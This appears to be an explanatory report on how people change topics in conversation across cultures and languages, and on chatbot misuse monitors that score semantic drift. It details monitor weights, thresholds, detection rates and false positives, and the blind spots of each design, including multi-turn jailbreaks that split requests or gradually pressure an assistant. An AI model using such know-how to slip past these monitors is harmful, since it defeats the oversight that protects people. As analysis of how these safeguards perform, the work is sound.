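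GPT-4 also labelled the purpose of each query. It often labelled requests for "unrelated" information as exploring a subject broadly to complete the same task. Someone planning a trip with their parents, one of the tasks in an earlier laboratory test, might ask about flights and then about walking shoes. The trip connects these otherwise unrelated queries, as the landlord's decision connects the son and the dog in Sacks's example.

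Web search raised the same problem long before chatbots. Searches aren't grouped into threads, so researchers often divide a person's queries into sessions, starting a new one after any pause longer than a set cutoff. The rate of topic changes within a session therefore depends on the cutoff. Suppose someone looks up train times, has lunch for 40 minutes and then looks for a birthday present. A 30-minute cutoff makes this two sessions with no topic change, while a one-hour cutoff makes it one session with a topic change. The 48-hour rule in Sierra Leone is a much looser version of this method.

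### Where there are figures

The table shows the share of user messages that change the topic, for each task and interface. A dash means the studies described here give no figure. The rate for everyday tasks comes from ThoughtTrace, the experiment with paid participants.

| Task | Chat window with separate threads | One continuous text thread | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 17% of follow-ups | – | – |
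| Writing | 20% to 26% of follow-ups (calculated from averages) | – | – |
| Network operations | 14% of follow-ups (calculated from totals) | About 30% (hypothetical) | – |
| Teaching | – | 66% of messages (new goals, including those after 48 hours) | – |
| Health questions | Counted, but no percentage published | – | – |
| Conversational search | Counted, but no percentage published | – | – |
| Planning or reflection | – | – | – |

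## How does topic changing vary across languages, cultures and speakers?

A sudden change of topic can puzzle one listener and seem ordinary to another. Researchers have found such differences at a dinner in California, among old schoolfriends in China and in bank managers' meetings. Their recordings show that abrupt changes can be normal among people with nothing to hide, but the samples are too small to estimate how often people of any nationality make them.

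### A New York style

Tannen (1981), in *New York Jewish Conversational Style*, analysed two and a half hours of talk at a Thanksgiving dinner in 1978. Three of the six people present, including Tannen, were New Yorkers of East European Jewish background. The other three came from Los Angeles and England. The New Yorkers changed topics abruptly, introduced new ones without hesitating, and raised them again if nobody took them up. They also preferred personal topics, talked fast and often spoke at the same time as someone else.

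At one point Tannen suddenly turned to Peter, another New Yorker, and asked, "Do you read?" Peter repeated the question after a pause, but was soon describing a novel about a housewife. They went on to how busy he was, how little he slept, and how much time he spent preparing food. Only the first question is a pivot. After that, each mostly answers a remark about the other's habits with one about their own. Tannen admits that an outsider might think they weren't communicating at all, but argues that these parallel remarks hold the conversation together.

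David, from Los Angeles, reacted differently to a similar question. He was talking about signs in American Sign Language when Tannen asked whether he had worked out for himself why a sign looked the way it did or somebody had told him. He hesitated, and eventually asked whether she meant him or a deaf person. The question was still about signs, but it moved abruptly from signs in general to David himself, and he felt "on the spot".

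Tannen interprets the New Yorkers' style as a way of showing involvement with other people. Her interpretation applies to the whole combination of habits, so it is weak support for the idea that an abrupt topic change shows involvement by itself. The other guests didn't always take the style that way. Tannen's book about the dinner, as quoted in the magazine Moment (2012), says that the jumps from topic to topic often left them "puzzled about what would be an appropriate comment".

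Generalising from one dinner is hard, especially since Tannen, who analysed the conversation, was one of the speakers. Tannen tried to correct for this by going over the analysis with the other guests. Tannen also reports that many people recognise the style when they hear it explained, particularly couples in which only one partner is a Jewish New Yorker. This is fairly weak evidence, since people who don't recognise the style have less reason to say so. Tannen suspects that many other New Yorkers share these habits and that some Jewish New Yorkers have few of them.

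Tannen argues that people take their own conversational habits for granted and draw conclusions about the intentions or personality of speakers whose habits differ. This may partly explain the stereotype of the "pushy" New Yorker. The designer of a safety monitor could make the same mistake by assuming that a user who changes topic abruptly must have a reason for doing so.

### Changes that nobody noticed

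*The practice and perception of unexpected topic switching in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhu, 2019) gives more direct evidence of how listeners react. Zhu recorded about 97 hours of informal conversation in a city in southeastern China and looked for places where someone brought up a new topic without any cue, before the current speaker had finished with the old one. Zhu counted only new topics that lasted at least three turns.

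In one example, former classmates at a reunion are discussing a local dialect that their families no longer speak. While one woman is still talking, a man called Fán tells another that the loofah she picked the other day belonged to Zhēnlì's family. She replies that somebody else stole it. Fán says people nowadays call this picking, not stealing, and the woman he interrupted nods and laughs.

Zhu showed six clips of such unannounced topic changes to ten of the participants, one at a time, and asked whether they noticed anything abnormal. None did, and when Zhu pointed out the topic changes, they called them normal or appropriate. They also thought that announcing a new topic would sound stiff in everyday conversation. For speakers like these, changing the topic without saying something like "by the way" is not a sign of evasion.

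Ten people from one city can't represent all Mandarin speakers. They were also judging conversations within their own social circle, and one of them, a doctoral student in linguistics, took part in all six conversations that Zhu reproduces. Zhu doesn't report how often speakers changed topic. Zhu also expects listeners in formal settings to disapprove of unannounced changes.

Some of the examples aren't pivots either. In one, three women are discussing surprising things one comes across in the United States when one of them begins a story about a visiting scholar she met on a bus there. Zhu counts this as unexpected because the speaker cuts in without a cue, but the story is clearly related to the discussion. An embedding of the words might therefore show less of a break than the label suggests.

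### Who ends a topic, and how

*Yappari, As I Thought* (Yamada, 2015) describes how American and Japanese bank managers marked topic changes differently. It analyses six meetings, two among Americans, two among Japanese and two mixed. In the American meeting it describes in most detail, three managers each introduced their own business and closed it with a phrase such as "That's all I have." In the Japanese one, the managers shared the turns more evenly, no topic belonged to anyone in particular, and they used silence to move to the next topic. The average silence before a new topic was 6.5 seconds in the Japanese meeting and 1.7 seconds in the American one.

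The longest silence, 8.2 seconds, came just before a manager called Tanaka brought up a regional meeting in August, beginning with "This talk is completely different but". Both the silence and the wording signaled the change of topic, and a transcript that left out the silence would still include the wording.

These averages come from only three people from each country, so they may reflect those individuals as much as their countries. One of the published totals is also wrong. Yamada reports 103 Japanese silences of more than 1.5 seconds, which must add up to at least 154 seconds, but gives their total as 107 seconds. The error doesn't necessarily affect the 6.5-second average, but it is reason to treat the exact figures with caution. Yamada also notes that the Americans used the same methods as the Japanese, but less often.

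The managers also ordered their business differently. The Americans started with finished deals and firm conclusions, while the Japanese began with matters that included everyone and left controversial ones until later. If a chatbot user does something similar, the thread might open with small talk or an easy question and reach the main request several messages later. A rule that compares each message with the opening would then detect a large drift when the user makes that request.

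A chatbot user can also be silent by leaving a thread for a while. If someone asks about a recipe in the morning and a tax form in the evening, most people would see the gap as the end of the first topic. A misuse monitor can take the gap into account only if it uses message times as well as text.

Comparing women and men, *Conversational Shift Work* found that when one speaker seemed to change the topic alone, that speaker was a man. However, such changes were a minority, and the study dates from 1988. The finding is also hard to apply to chatbots because it concerns who controls a shared conversation, and both women and men can change the topic with a chatbot without negotiating.

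### Speaking a second language

People may change topic more clumsily in a language they are still learning. *Native and non native speakers of English in conversation* cites influential studies from 1981 and 1983 in which native speakers started most of the topics, accepted abrupt new topics from non-native speakers, and went along with topic changes that the non-native speakers had not intended. A learner might change the topic unintentionally by, for instance, misunderstanding a question and answering a different one.

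Later research is more positive about learners. In *Negotiating topic changes*, Morris-Adams (2016) objects to the tendency to see conversations between learners and native speakers as inevitably full of problems. Morris-Adams (2014) had already found that learners started topics in everyday conversations about as often as native speakers did. Both groups linked new topics to old ones by repeating words, asking questions and comparing their countries.

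Black and Barron (2018), in *Learner pragmatics at the discourse level*, tested whether this also holds when people have a set subject to discuss. They recorded Skype conversations between German students of English and Irish native speakers, who were asked to discuss women in management, and examined how statements that introduced something new were linked to the talk before them. The links included contrast and membership of the same class, as when "I had to work last night" follows "I went to the movies last night". The learners used much the same links as the native speakers, but had some trouble with the connecting words.

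In one of the conversations, the Irish student asks when Uber came to Germany. The German student doesn't know, and asks whether Google owns it. From Google they move on to satellite pictures of their own homes. Each step makes sense, so this is a stepwise transition, but its drift from the opening would be high because the pictures have little to do with Uber and even less to do with women in management.

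Learners' trouble with connecting words could affect a human reviewer's judgment more than it affects an embedding. If a learner leaves out "anyway", or uses "so" to start a sentence that doesn't follow from the previous one, the topic change may look odd to a native speaker. Learners in these studies were talking to a person who could ask what they meant. A chatbot user can instead switch to another language, which creates a separate problem for software.

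### Memory and development

Some people find it hard to keep to a topic because of a medical or developmental condition. Dementia can make someone lose track of what a conversation was about. Some autistic people return often to a favourite subject, or begin a new one without the introduction that other people expect. Many people without these conditions do the same, and not everyone with them does.

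These habits don't necessarily all raise the drift score. Someone who forgets having asked a question and asks it again produces two almost identical messages, with a drift near 0. If someone keeps returning to trains during a chat about a job application, similarity would drop at each switch to trains and at each switch back. But if the chat had begun with trains, a rule that measures drift from the opening would count the job application as drift.

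A monitor cannot tell why someone behaves this way, and a change of topic would be a very poor basis for guessing a diagnosis. The public logs don't show how often this behavior occurs either. WildChat, for instance, records a user's country and language but no medical information, so these users' messages are mixed in with everyone else's.

### What the chat logs show about countries

Chat logs are much larger than the samples of recorded talk, but they are hard to compare by country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 37,845 WildChat conversations whose metadata gave the country as Australia. About a third involved writing, a fifth were requests for information, and 17% were what the researchers call self-expression, which includes greetings, personal reflection and role play. The researchers gave each conversation one main topic, so these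 shares don't show how often people changed the subject mid-conversation.

The study does show why national averages could mislead. Conversations about translation had 1.35 exchanges on average, while those about tutoring or health had 3.13. Suppose every user changes topic in 15% of follow-ups, whatever the task:

- Translation: 0.35 follow-ups × 0.15 = about 5 topic changes per 100 conversations
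- Tutoring or health: 2.13 follow-ups × 0.15 = about 32 topic changes per 100 conversations

If people in one country used a chatbot mainly for translation and people in another used it mainly for tutoring, the first group would seem more focused, even if both groups changed topic equally often when they had the chance. Uses do vary by country in WildChat. Ma and colleagues classified 84% of a sample of conversations from China as work-related, compared with 61% from Australia, 51% from the United States and 41% from the United Kingdom. They warn against treating these figures as a controlled comparison between countries.

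The conversations labelled as Australian may also not be representative of people in Australia. Persian was the second most common language in them, at 11.3%. That is about twice the share of Chinese, although many more people in Australia speak Chinese at home. The cause could be a few very active users, or people abroad whose internet traffic passed through Australia.

Self-expression also rose from generally under 10% of monthly conversations before December 2024 to 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people were broadening their use of ChatGPT. But WildChat also received large numbers of automated messages in this period, including those involving the group-chat character Zexy that Hicke and Tomlinson found. Role play counts as self-expression, so automated messages may account for some of the apparent change in Australians' habits.

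Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, avoided some of these problems by asking people to donate their own ChatGPT histories. Their 300 participants lived in the United States, Germany, Italy, Spain and France, and had each had at least 100 conversations. GPT-4o described the main topic of each conversation, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 40 topics. They then measured how varied each person's topics were with *Shannon diversity*:

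H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of a person's conversations on the first topic, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. If someone has only one topic, H is 0. If they divide their conversations equally among n topics, H is ln n.

Average diversity rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by the middle of 2025. If the researchers calculated this with natural logarithms, that is like going from about three equally common topics to between five and six. Part of the rise may come from people using the chatbot more, since having more conversations in a month gives them more chances to cover different topics.

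Diversity across a person's history is different from pivots within a thread. Someone who opens six threads on six different topics and stays on topic in each has a diversity of ln 6, or 1.79, and no pivots. Someone who jumps between ten topics in a single thread would have a diversity of 0, because each conversation gets only one label. The rise in diversity that Karnam and colleagues found therefore shows that people brought a wider range of subjects to ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether they mixed those subjects in the same thread.

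The donated conversations suggest that ordinary conversations with AI are longer than WildChat implies. They averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 among similarly active WildChat users. If 15% of follow-ups change the topic in both datasets, the average donated conversation has 0.75 topic changes and the average WildChat conversation has 0.24. The donated conversations also lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.4 hours for WildChat, so some people must have returned to the same conversation days or weeks later.

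Karnam and colleagues also looked at how users responded when ChatGPT ended a reply with a question or suggested what to do next. Users followed the suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and didn't in 24.6%, so they passed over about 57% of the suggestions they got (24.6 / 42.9). The other 57.1% of exchanges had no suggestion. Many of the users who passed over a suggestion may have stayed on the same subject and asked something else, and GPT-4o's labels for how users responded were right only 75% of the time. Still, ignoring the assistant's question appears to be common outside health chats too.

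To compare pivot rates between countries or languages, researchers would need conversations from the same service and period, with a similar mix of tasks and without the automated messages. Otherwise they could easily mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference in national habits. The teachers in Sierra Leone, for example, used a different interface from most users in the public logs, as well as being from a different country. Speakers of each language would also need to check the labels, because a model that recognises pivots well in English may do worse in Yoruba.

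### When the language changes but the topic doesn't

Suppose someone asks in English how to word a letter to a landlord, then asks in Persian whether the letter is polite enough. The topic is the same, but the two messages may have no words in common. Whether their embeddings are close depends on the encoder. An encoder trained almost entirely on English text may capture little of the Persian message's meaning. Developers train multilingual encoders to place translations close together, but a message's language can still affect its embedding.

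A simplified model shows how this could mislead a monitor. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and is the sum of a topic part and a language part, which are at right angles. The parts for different topics are also at right angles to each other, as are the parts for different languages. Let w be the language part's share of the squared length. Then two messages on the same topic in different languages have a cosine similarity of 1 − w, and two messages on different topics in the same language have a cosine similarity of w. The table gives the drift scores for two invented encoders.

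| Change from the previous message | Drift if w = 0.3 | Drift if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic, different language | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Different topic, same language | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Different topic, different language | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first encoder correctly flags both changes of topic and ignores the change of language. The second flags the person who asked about the same letter in Persian and misses the person who changed topic in English. No threshold can fix the second encoder's errors, because any threshold low enough to flag a change of topic within one language will also flag every switch of language. Real encoders don't separate topic and language this neatly, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

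The number of alerts also depends on how often a person switches languages. If a rule compares each message with the one before it, someone who alternates between English and Persian would trigger it at every switch, while someone who switched once and stayed in Persian would trigger it only once. If the rule compares each message with an English opening, the second person would trigger more alerts than the first, because every message after the switch is in Persian.

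People have ordinary reasons to mix languages. Translation was the most common use in the Australian conversations, at 9%, and users may well paste a text in one language and discuss it in another. Others know a technical term only in English, or switch out of English when they can't find a word. The user who asked whether "lao sao zi" is a compliment wrote a Chinese phrase in Latin letters, which an encoder might not recognise as Chinese. Ma and colleagues found 65 languages in the Australian data, but they count the language of each conversation, so their figures don't measure how often users switched partway through.

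A developer could test for the problem by translating harmless messages and comparing the cosine between each message and its translation with the cosine between unrelated messages in one language. If many translations score as low as the unrelated pairs, the monitor will treat a change of language as a change of topic, and people who use more than one language will get false alarms more often than other users. The test has to cover each pair of languages that users are likely to mix, because an encoder could handle English and French well and English and Persian badly.

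Translating all the conversations into one language before comparing them would remove the direct effect of the language, but would add the translator's mistakes and guesses. In one of Zhu's conversations, a man says that marriage is a big problem because children follow, and a woman replies with words that literally mean "no time". Zhu's translation is "You wouldn't have time." The translator had to supply the "you". Another translator might have written "I don't have time", which sounds much more like a change of subject.

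A monitor could also compare summaries instead of messages. Karnam and colleagues embedded GPT-4o's short descriptions of conversations, and a monitor could do something similar for each message, with all the descriptions in the same language. The description could also fill in what a short message leaves unsaid, such as which letter the user means. But this would require an extra language model call for each message, which would give up much of the compute savings that made the drift score attractive.

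## How do misuse monitors use similarity, and how many ordinary conversations do they flag?

In a 2026 test, a drift score used alone flagged 64% of ordinary conversations when set to catch 90% of harmful ones. Designers usually combine drift with other signals. In the same test, a fixed weighted sum of three signals did worse than drift alone, while a program that learned from examples how to combine them did much better.

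### A monitor with three signals

The test comes from Mishra and colleagues, who published their design in July 2026. Their monitor updates three scores after each exchange:

- *Drift* is the drift score, from 0 to 2, between the user's declared intent and a summary of the conversation so far.
- *Accumulation* measures how much sensitive information the assistant has given out about particular people, organisations or places. It ranges from 0 to 1.
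- *Refusal trend* is positive if the assistant has been refusing or hedging less often in its recent replies.

To put the scores on one scale, the monitor halves the drift and passes the refusal trend through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, with "no change" at 0.5. It then adds them up with these default weights:

total = 0.35 × (drift / 2) + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × rescaled refusal trend

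By default, the monitor gives a warning when the total reaches 0.45. The separate scores have their own warning levels of 0.85 for drift, 0.20 for accumulation and 0.35 for the refusal trend. Reaching any of these levels does not block the conversation.

Mishra and colleagues don't say whether the 0.85 setting applies to drift before or after halving. Before halving, it means a cosine of 0.15 or less, which a change of subject can easily produce. After halving, it means a drift of 1.7 and a cosine of −0.7, so the two embeddings would have to point in nearly opposite directions. The first reading is more likely, because ordinary texts hardly ever have such opposed embeddings and because the setting's name uses the symbol for the original score.

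Suppose a user asks for help planning a weekend in Lisbon, then which district to stay in, and then how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. I assume the last message has a drift of 0.87, about the average distance between unrelated WildChat requests as measured with one of OpenAI's encoders. The assistant doesn't refuse any of these requests and gives out little sensitive information.

| User's message | Drift | Accumulation | Rescaled refusal trend | Total |
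|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a weekend in Lisbon | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Which district should I stay in? | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper? | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

The last total is 0.35 × 0.435 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.27, far below 0.45. But the drift of 0.87 is above 0.85, so the question about the jumper triggers a drift warning. A different encoder, or a summary that still mentions Lisbon, might lower the drift enough to avoid the warning.

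A pivot can't bring the total to 0.45 by itself. With a cosine of 0, drift contributes only 0.175 and a steady refusal rate contributes 0.10, so accumulation would still have to reach 0.39. This fits Mishra and colleagues' caution that drift alone should not trigger an intervention. The separate warning level for drift fits less well, because they count a warning as an intervention.

The example also reveals a problem with the defaults. Even the first message has a total of 0.10, because the formula rescales a steady refusal rate to 0.5. Mishra and colleagues say they chose the defaults using simulated benign conversations whose totals stayed below 0.09, but the formula can't give a total that low unless the assistant's refusal rate is rising.

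A harmless change of topic can also raise the refusal trend. If an assistant hedges on a question about medicines and then plainly answers one about a jumper, it hedges less only because the second question is easier to answer.

### What drift does by itself

Mishra and colleagues tested drift on 972 conversations with three user messages each. In 750 of them, which they describe as human-written, the user moves gradually towards something harmful. The other 222 are benign ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. They scored each conversation by the highest drift it reached, which gave an *AUROC* of 0.616.

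The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, benign conversations tend to score higher than harmful ones.

For example, suppose three harmful conversations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two benign ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each harmful conversation with each benign one gives six pairs. The harmful conversation scores higher in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

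The AUROC measures only the ranking, but a working monitor also needs a threshold. To catch all three harmful conversations in the example, the threshold can be no higher than 0.4. A threshold that low also flags the benign conversation that scored 0.7, so the false positive rate is 50%.

In the test of drift, the threshold that flagged 90% of the harmful conversations also flagged 64.4% of the benign ones (143 of 222). A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by only about 1.4 (0.90/0.644).

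Pivots probably explain fewer than half of these false alarms. A conversation with three user messages has two follow-ups. If 10% to 15% of follow-ups are pivots, between 19% and 28% of such conversations contain at least one, well short of the 64% flagged.

The other false alarms occur because the threshold has to be low. Conversations that become harmful gradually can stay on one subject and have low drift, so a threshold low enough to catch 90% of them also flags many ordinary follow-ups. A higher threshold would avoid flagging most ordinary users, but it would miss the harmful conversations that stayed closest to their opening subject.

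The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.063 on the same 972 conversations, so the benign conversation scored higher in about 94% of pairs. At a 90% detection rate, it flagged 98.7% of the benign conversations. Mishra and colleagues got a similar result in a smaller test and attributed it to drift, which they say "responds to topical diversity rather than harmful content". But drift can't be the whole explanation, because drift alone ranked the 972 conversations slightly better than chance. The accumulation score may contribute more, since an ordinary conversation about travel or history can mention many people and places.

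### Matched conversations and a learned score

A monitor might also do well in a test only because the harmful and benign conversations are about different subjects. To prevent this, Mishra and colleagues generated pairs of conversations on similar subjects, one harmful and one benign, each eight exchanges long. They then had a language model reword the templates they had used, to check that a monitor was not just recognising certain phrases.

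They also trained a small neural network to combine the signals. After each exchange, the network receives the three scores and a few other facts, such as the length of the reply. It learns from labelled conversations how these change when something is wrong. As a further comparison, they had the language model GPT-4o mini read each whole conversation and judge it.

| Monitor | AUROC, 972 conversations | False positive rate | AUROC, matched and reworded | False positive rate |
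|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alone | 0.616 | 64.4% | 0.616 | 70.8% |
| Weighted sum | 0.063 | 98.7% | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| Learned score | 0.929 | 15.3% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | – | – | 1.000 | 0% |

The false positive rates are for thresholds meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations. The learned score flagged 34 of the 222 benign conversations in the set of 972, and a flag multiplied the odds of harm by about 5.9. This is far better than drift alone, but at that rate a monitor would still flag about one ordinary conversation in seven.

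The averages for drift in the matched conversations hide extreme differences between kinds of harm:

| Kind of harmful conversation | AUROC of drift, original wording | AUROC of drift, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibited request split into parts | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Gradual pressure on the assistant | 1.000 | 0.936 |
| Gathering private details about someone | 0.000 | 0.313 |

An AUROC of 0 means that every benign conversation had a higher drift score than every harmful one. The benign conversations of this kind were about famous people, such as Marie Curie. Mishra and colleagues point out that these contain more recognisable names, which would explain a high accumulation score. But the drift score doesn't count names, so it is unclear why it failed. One possibility is that questions about a scientist vary more than questions about a private person, because they cover childhood, research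 and prizes.

The nearly perfect results for the other two kinds may also be misleading. A program built these conversations from templates, so drift could reflect how the templates were written. Drift did much worse on the 972 conversations, which came from elsewhere.

The learned score's 15.3% comes from a threshold chosen on the same conversations it was tested on. When Mishra and colleagues instead used a threshold chosen on the generated conversations, a closely related version flagged only 1.8% of the benign conversations but caught just 20.7% of the harmful ones. The network also did badly on some kinds of harm missing from its training. After training on four other kinds, it had an AUROC of 0.259 on requests split into parts, well below chance.

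The learned score was also tested on 1,000 longer ShareGPT conversations, but the published results conflict. For the same version and threshold, the false positive rate is 0 in the paper's text and 60% in a table, so the test doesn't settle how many ordinary users the score would flag.

GPT-4o mini made no mistakes on the matched conversations, but those were generated, and perfect results on them don't guarantee good results on real ones. Mishra and colleagues consider the model too slow and expensive for routine monitoring, and object to sending conversations to another company. They put the cost at about $0.0003 per conversation, or $300 per million, so delay and privacy seem to be better objections than cost. However, a delay of one to three seconds matters little if the monitor reviews conversations after they end.

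### A running risk score

A second design counts a change of subject as one of several warning signs. Kulkarni and Namer (2025), in *Temporal Context Awareness*, describe a monitor that updates a risk score after every exchange:

new risk = a × previous risk + b × rating + c × pattern score

A language model rates how risky the latest exchange is. The pattern score adds points for a change of subject, a change of language, signs of urgency and prohibited content. The monitor gives a warning at a risk of 1.65 and blocks the conversation at 2.475.

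Kulkarni and Namer show the scores for one harmful conversation. The first exchange has a rating of 4 and a pattern score of 0.6, which gives a risk of 2.12 and a warning. The second has a rating of 5 and the same pattern score, which gives 3.256 and a block. These totals fit weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

- First exchange: 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.12
- Second exchange: 0.3 × 2.12 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.256

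With these weights, a change of subject has little direct effect on the risk. The pattern score of 0.6 came from two signs, a change of subject and prohibited content. If they count equally, the change of subject adds 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. However, the language model's rating also depends on shifts in intent. If it rates an exchange one point higher because the subject has changed, this adds another 0.5.

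The pattern score also rises when people use more than one language, even if they are doing nothing harmful. For example, it would rise for someone who asks about a letter to a landlord in English and then in Persian. Kulkarni and Namer acknowledge that they have not tested the monitor across languages.

They report no tests on benign conversations either. All their test conversations came from a collection of deliberate attempts to misuse a model, so they have no false positive rate. They describe one of these attempts in detail. They say that warnings or blocks "may occur in only 2-5% of exchanges", but give no data to support this. Even if that's true, the share of conversations affected would be higher. If exchanges are independent, a 2% to 5% chance of intervention at each one means an 11% to 26% chance of at least one intervention in a conversation of six exchanges.

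Kulkarni and Namer also warn that setting the weights or thresholds wrong by 10% to 15% can cause too many false positives or let harmful conversations through. Suppose a user has a long conversation about a slightly sensitive subject, and the language model rates every exchange 2. With the weights above, the risk goes from 1.00 to 1.30, 1.39 and 1.42, and levels off at 1.43, below the warning threshold of 1.65. If the designer had set the threshold 15% lower, at 1.40, the user would get a warning at the fourth exchange and every one after it.

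### Long conversations

Differences in conversation length can make a monitor look much better than it is. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) used the path of a conversation's embeddings to tell successful misuse attempts from failed ones, with no benign conversations included. The AUROC fell from 0.991 to between 0.65 and 0.70 once all the conversations had the same length, so they attributed 95% of the original separation to length.

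Mishra and colleagues had the same problem with the collection that supplied their 750 harmful conversations. These all had three user messages, while the conversations in the comparison group had one, so counting messages gave an AUROC of 1. The weighted sum scored 0.9999 on this collection but 0.063 when the benign conversations also had three user messages.

Ordinary users, too, are more likely to be flagged in longer conversations if a monitor flags a conversation as soon as any message crosses the threshold. If each message had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a user would have a 40% chance of at least one within ten messages. The teachers in Sierra Leone had WhatsApp threads that averaged 86 messages, and over that many the chance would be about 99%.

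### The case for watching the whole conversation

A service still can't rely on checking messages one at a time. *DeepContext* (2026), which proposes a monitor that keeps a memory of the conversation, says that filters of this kind assume the latest message contains enough information to judge whether it is safe. But a question about when a delivery driver finishes work is ordinary unless the user said earlier that they want to hurt the driver.

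In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler provide evidence that the relations between messages matter for detection. They trained a classifier that turns each message into an embedding and then learns how the messages relate to one another. It detected 92.1% of the harmful conversations in their test and flagged 2.8% of the safe ones, or about 230 of 8,182. When they replaced the part that relates the messages with a plain average of the embeddings, the detection rate fell to 75.6% and the false positive rate rose to 4.6%.

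Hu and colleagues also compared the full classifier, which can look back at the individual words of each message, with a version that could only compare one embedding per message. The second version detected nearly as many harmful conversations (90.8%) but flagged 5.1% of the safe ones. They suggest that it reacted to the structure of harmless instructional conversations. Access to the words nearly halved the false positives, which is a reason to doubt monitors that track only how a conversation moves from one embedding to the next.

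Giving a model more of the conversation doesn't always improve detection much. The language model Llama 3.3 70B detected 36.2% of the harmful conversations when it read the last four messages. It detected 37.0% when it read the full conversation three times, looking for something different each time, and took the majority verdict.

Hu and colleagues generated some of the safe conversations in this test to resemble misuse, with features such as topic shifts and unusual length. They don't give a separate false positive rate for these, so the overall 2.8% doesn't show how often the classifier flags a harmless change of topic.

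Extra context can even make a monitor worse. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that calculates how a language model's internal parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to agree to a request. The monitor then uses cosine similarity to compare the direction of that change with the direction typical of unsafe requests. Against 2,000 WildChat conversations, the AUROC was 0.810 when the monitor scored each user message separately, 0.761 with three messages at a time and 0.738 with all of them together. The researchers think the harmless messages diluted the signal. With a second language model, scoring all the messages together worked best, but the AUROC was only 0.591.

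The study by Sheta and colleagues also shows how misleading artificial benign conversations can be. They first chose a threshold using 183 conversations that a language model had written about cooking, travel and similar subjects. With three messages at a time, the monitor flagged 8.7% of these. At the same threshold, it flagged 1,817 of 2,000 WildChat conversations (90.85%). Some of those did contain text that looked like attempted misuse, but it's very unlikely that nine in ten did. A designer needs real traffic to set a usable threshold, because the artificial conversations were mostly short, polished and on topic and gave little idea of what the monitor would do with real users.

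A monitor can also look across messages without measuring their similarity. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes one that searches for a list of suspicious phrases and adds up the evidence over the conversation. It detected 90.8% of 588 harmful conversations and flagged 121 of 10,066 benign ones, or 1.2%. The false alarms came from role play, fiction and discussions of what AI can do, in which users had innocently written phrases on the list. A change of topic, such as asking about a wool jumper while planning a holiday, wouldn't by itself trigger this monitor. The monitor can only catch wording that someone thought to put on the list, so its detection rate could be much lower in real use.

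### What is known about monitors in use

Public evidence does not show that large chatbot services treat a drop in similarity as a sign of misuse. The work from OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned earlier relies on models that interpret what a conversation means. But companies have good reason to keep the details of their monitors private, so they could be using a drift score as one signal among many without users knowing.

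Safety filters that developers can add to their own chatbots are somewhat better documented. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) compared seven commercial, open-source and academic filters, using official documents, published papers and vendors' statements available up to mid-2025. Amazon's and Microsoft's products checked each message or request without analysing the whole conversation for gradual misuse. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails could track a conversation, but only through rules that developers wrote, and had no dedicated way to detect gradual misuse. The comparison is more than a year old, and Patil was arguing for a new design, but it suggests that drift monitoring was not a standard feature at the time.

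Patil's own design, meant for government chatbots, had a detection rate of 72.9% and a false positive rate of 13.8% in simulation. Patil also reports an "effective" false positive rate of 2.9%, which evidently leaves out benign cases that the system flagged but didn't block. If so, about 11% of benign cases were flagged but not blocked. These figures cover four layers of checks combined, and many of the test cases were single prompts with no earlier message to drift from, so they are weak evidence about drift.

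Mishra and colleagues did not test their monitor on logs from a working service either, and they describe their suggestions for using it in companies and schools as hypotheses. It is therefore unknown how many users of any live chatbot have been warned, or had a conversation sent for review, because they changed the subject.

Monitoring for drift is easier to justify in a service with a narrow purpose. Mishra and colleagues recommend giving drift the most weight in educational tools, where the monitor can compare the conversation with the aim of the lesson. If a pupil asks a maths tutor about football, the tutor might reasonably steer them back to the exercise. The drift score here measures whether the pupil is on task, and a high score is no reason to record the question as attempted misuse.

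## What does a false alarm cost, and who pays?

If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that relies on drift alone raises about 715 false alarms for every harmful conversation it catches. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the service does when a conversation is flagged. A log entry does the user little harm, but users can lose their work if the service suspends their account.

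### From rates to people

If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones flags 900 of them and misses 100. All the false alarms come from the other 999,000 conversations. The table gives the number of false alarms at four false positive rates, and the precision if harm is more or less common than one in a thousand.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million | Precision if 1 in 100 is harmful | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
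|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64.4% | About 643,000 | 1.4% | 0.14% | 0.014% |
| 15.3% | About 153,000 | 5.6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 48% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | About 500 | 95% | 64% | 15% |

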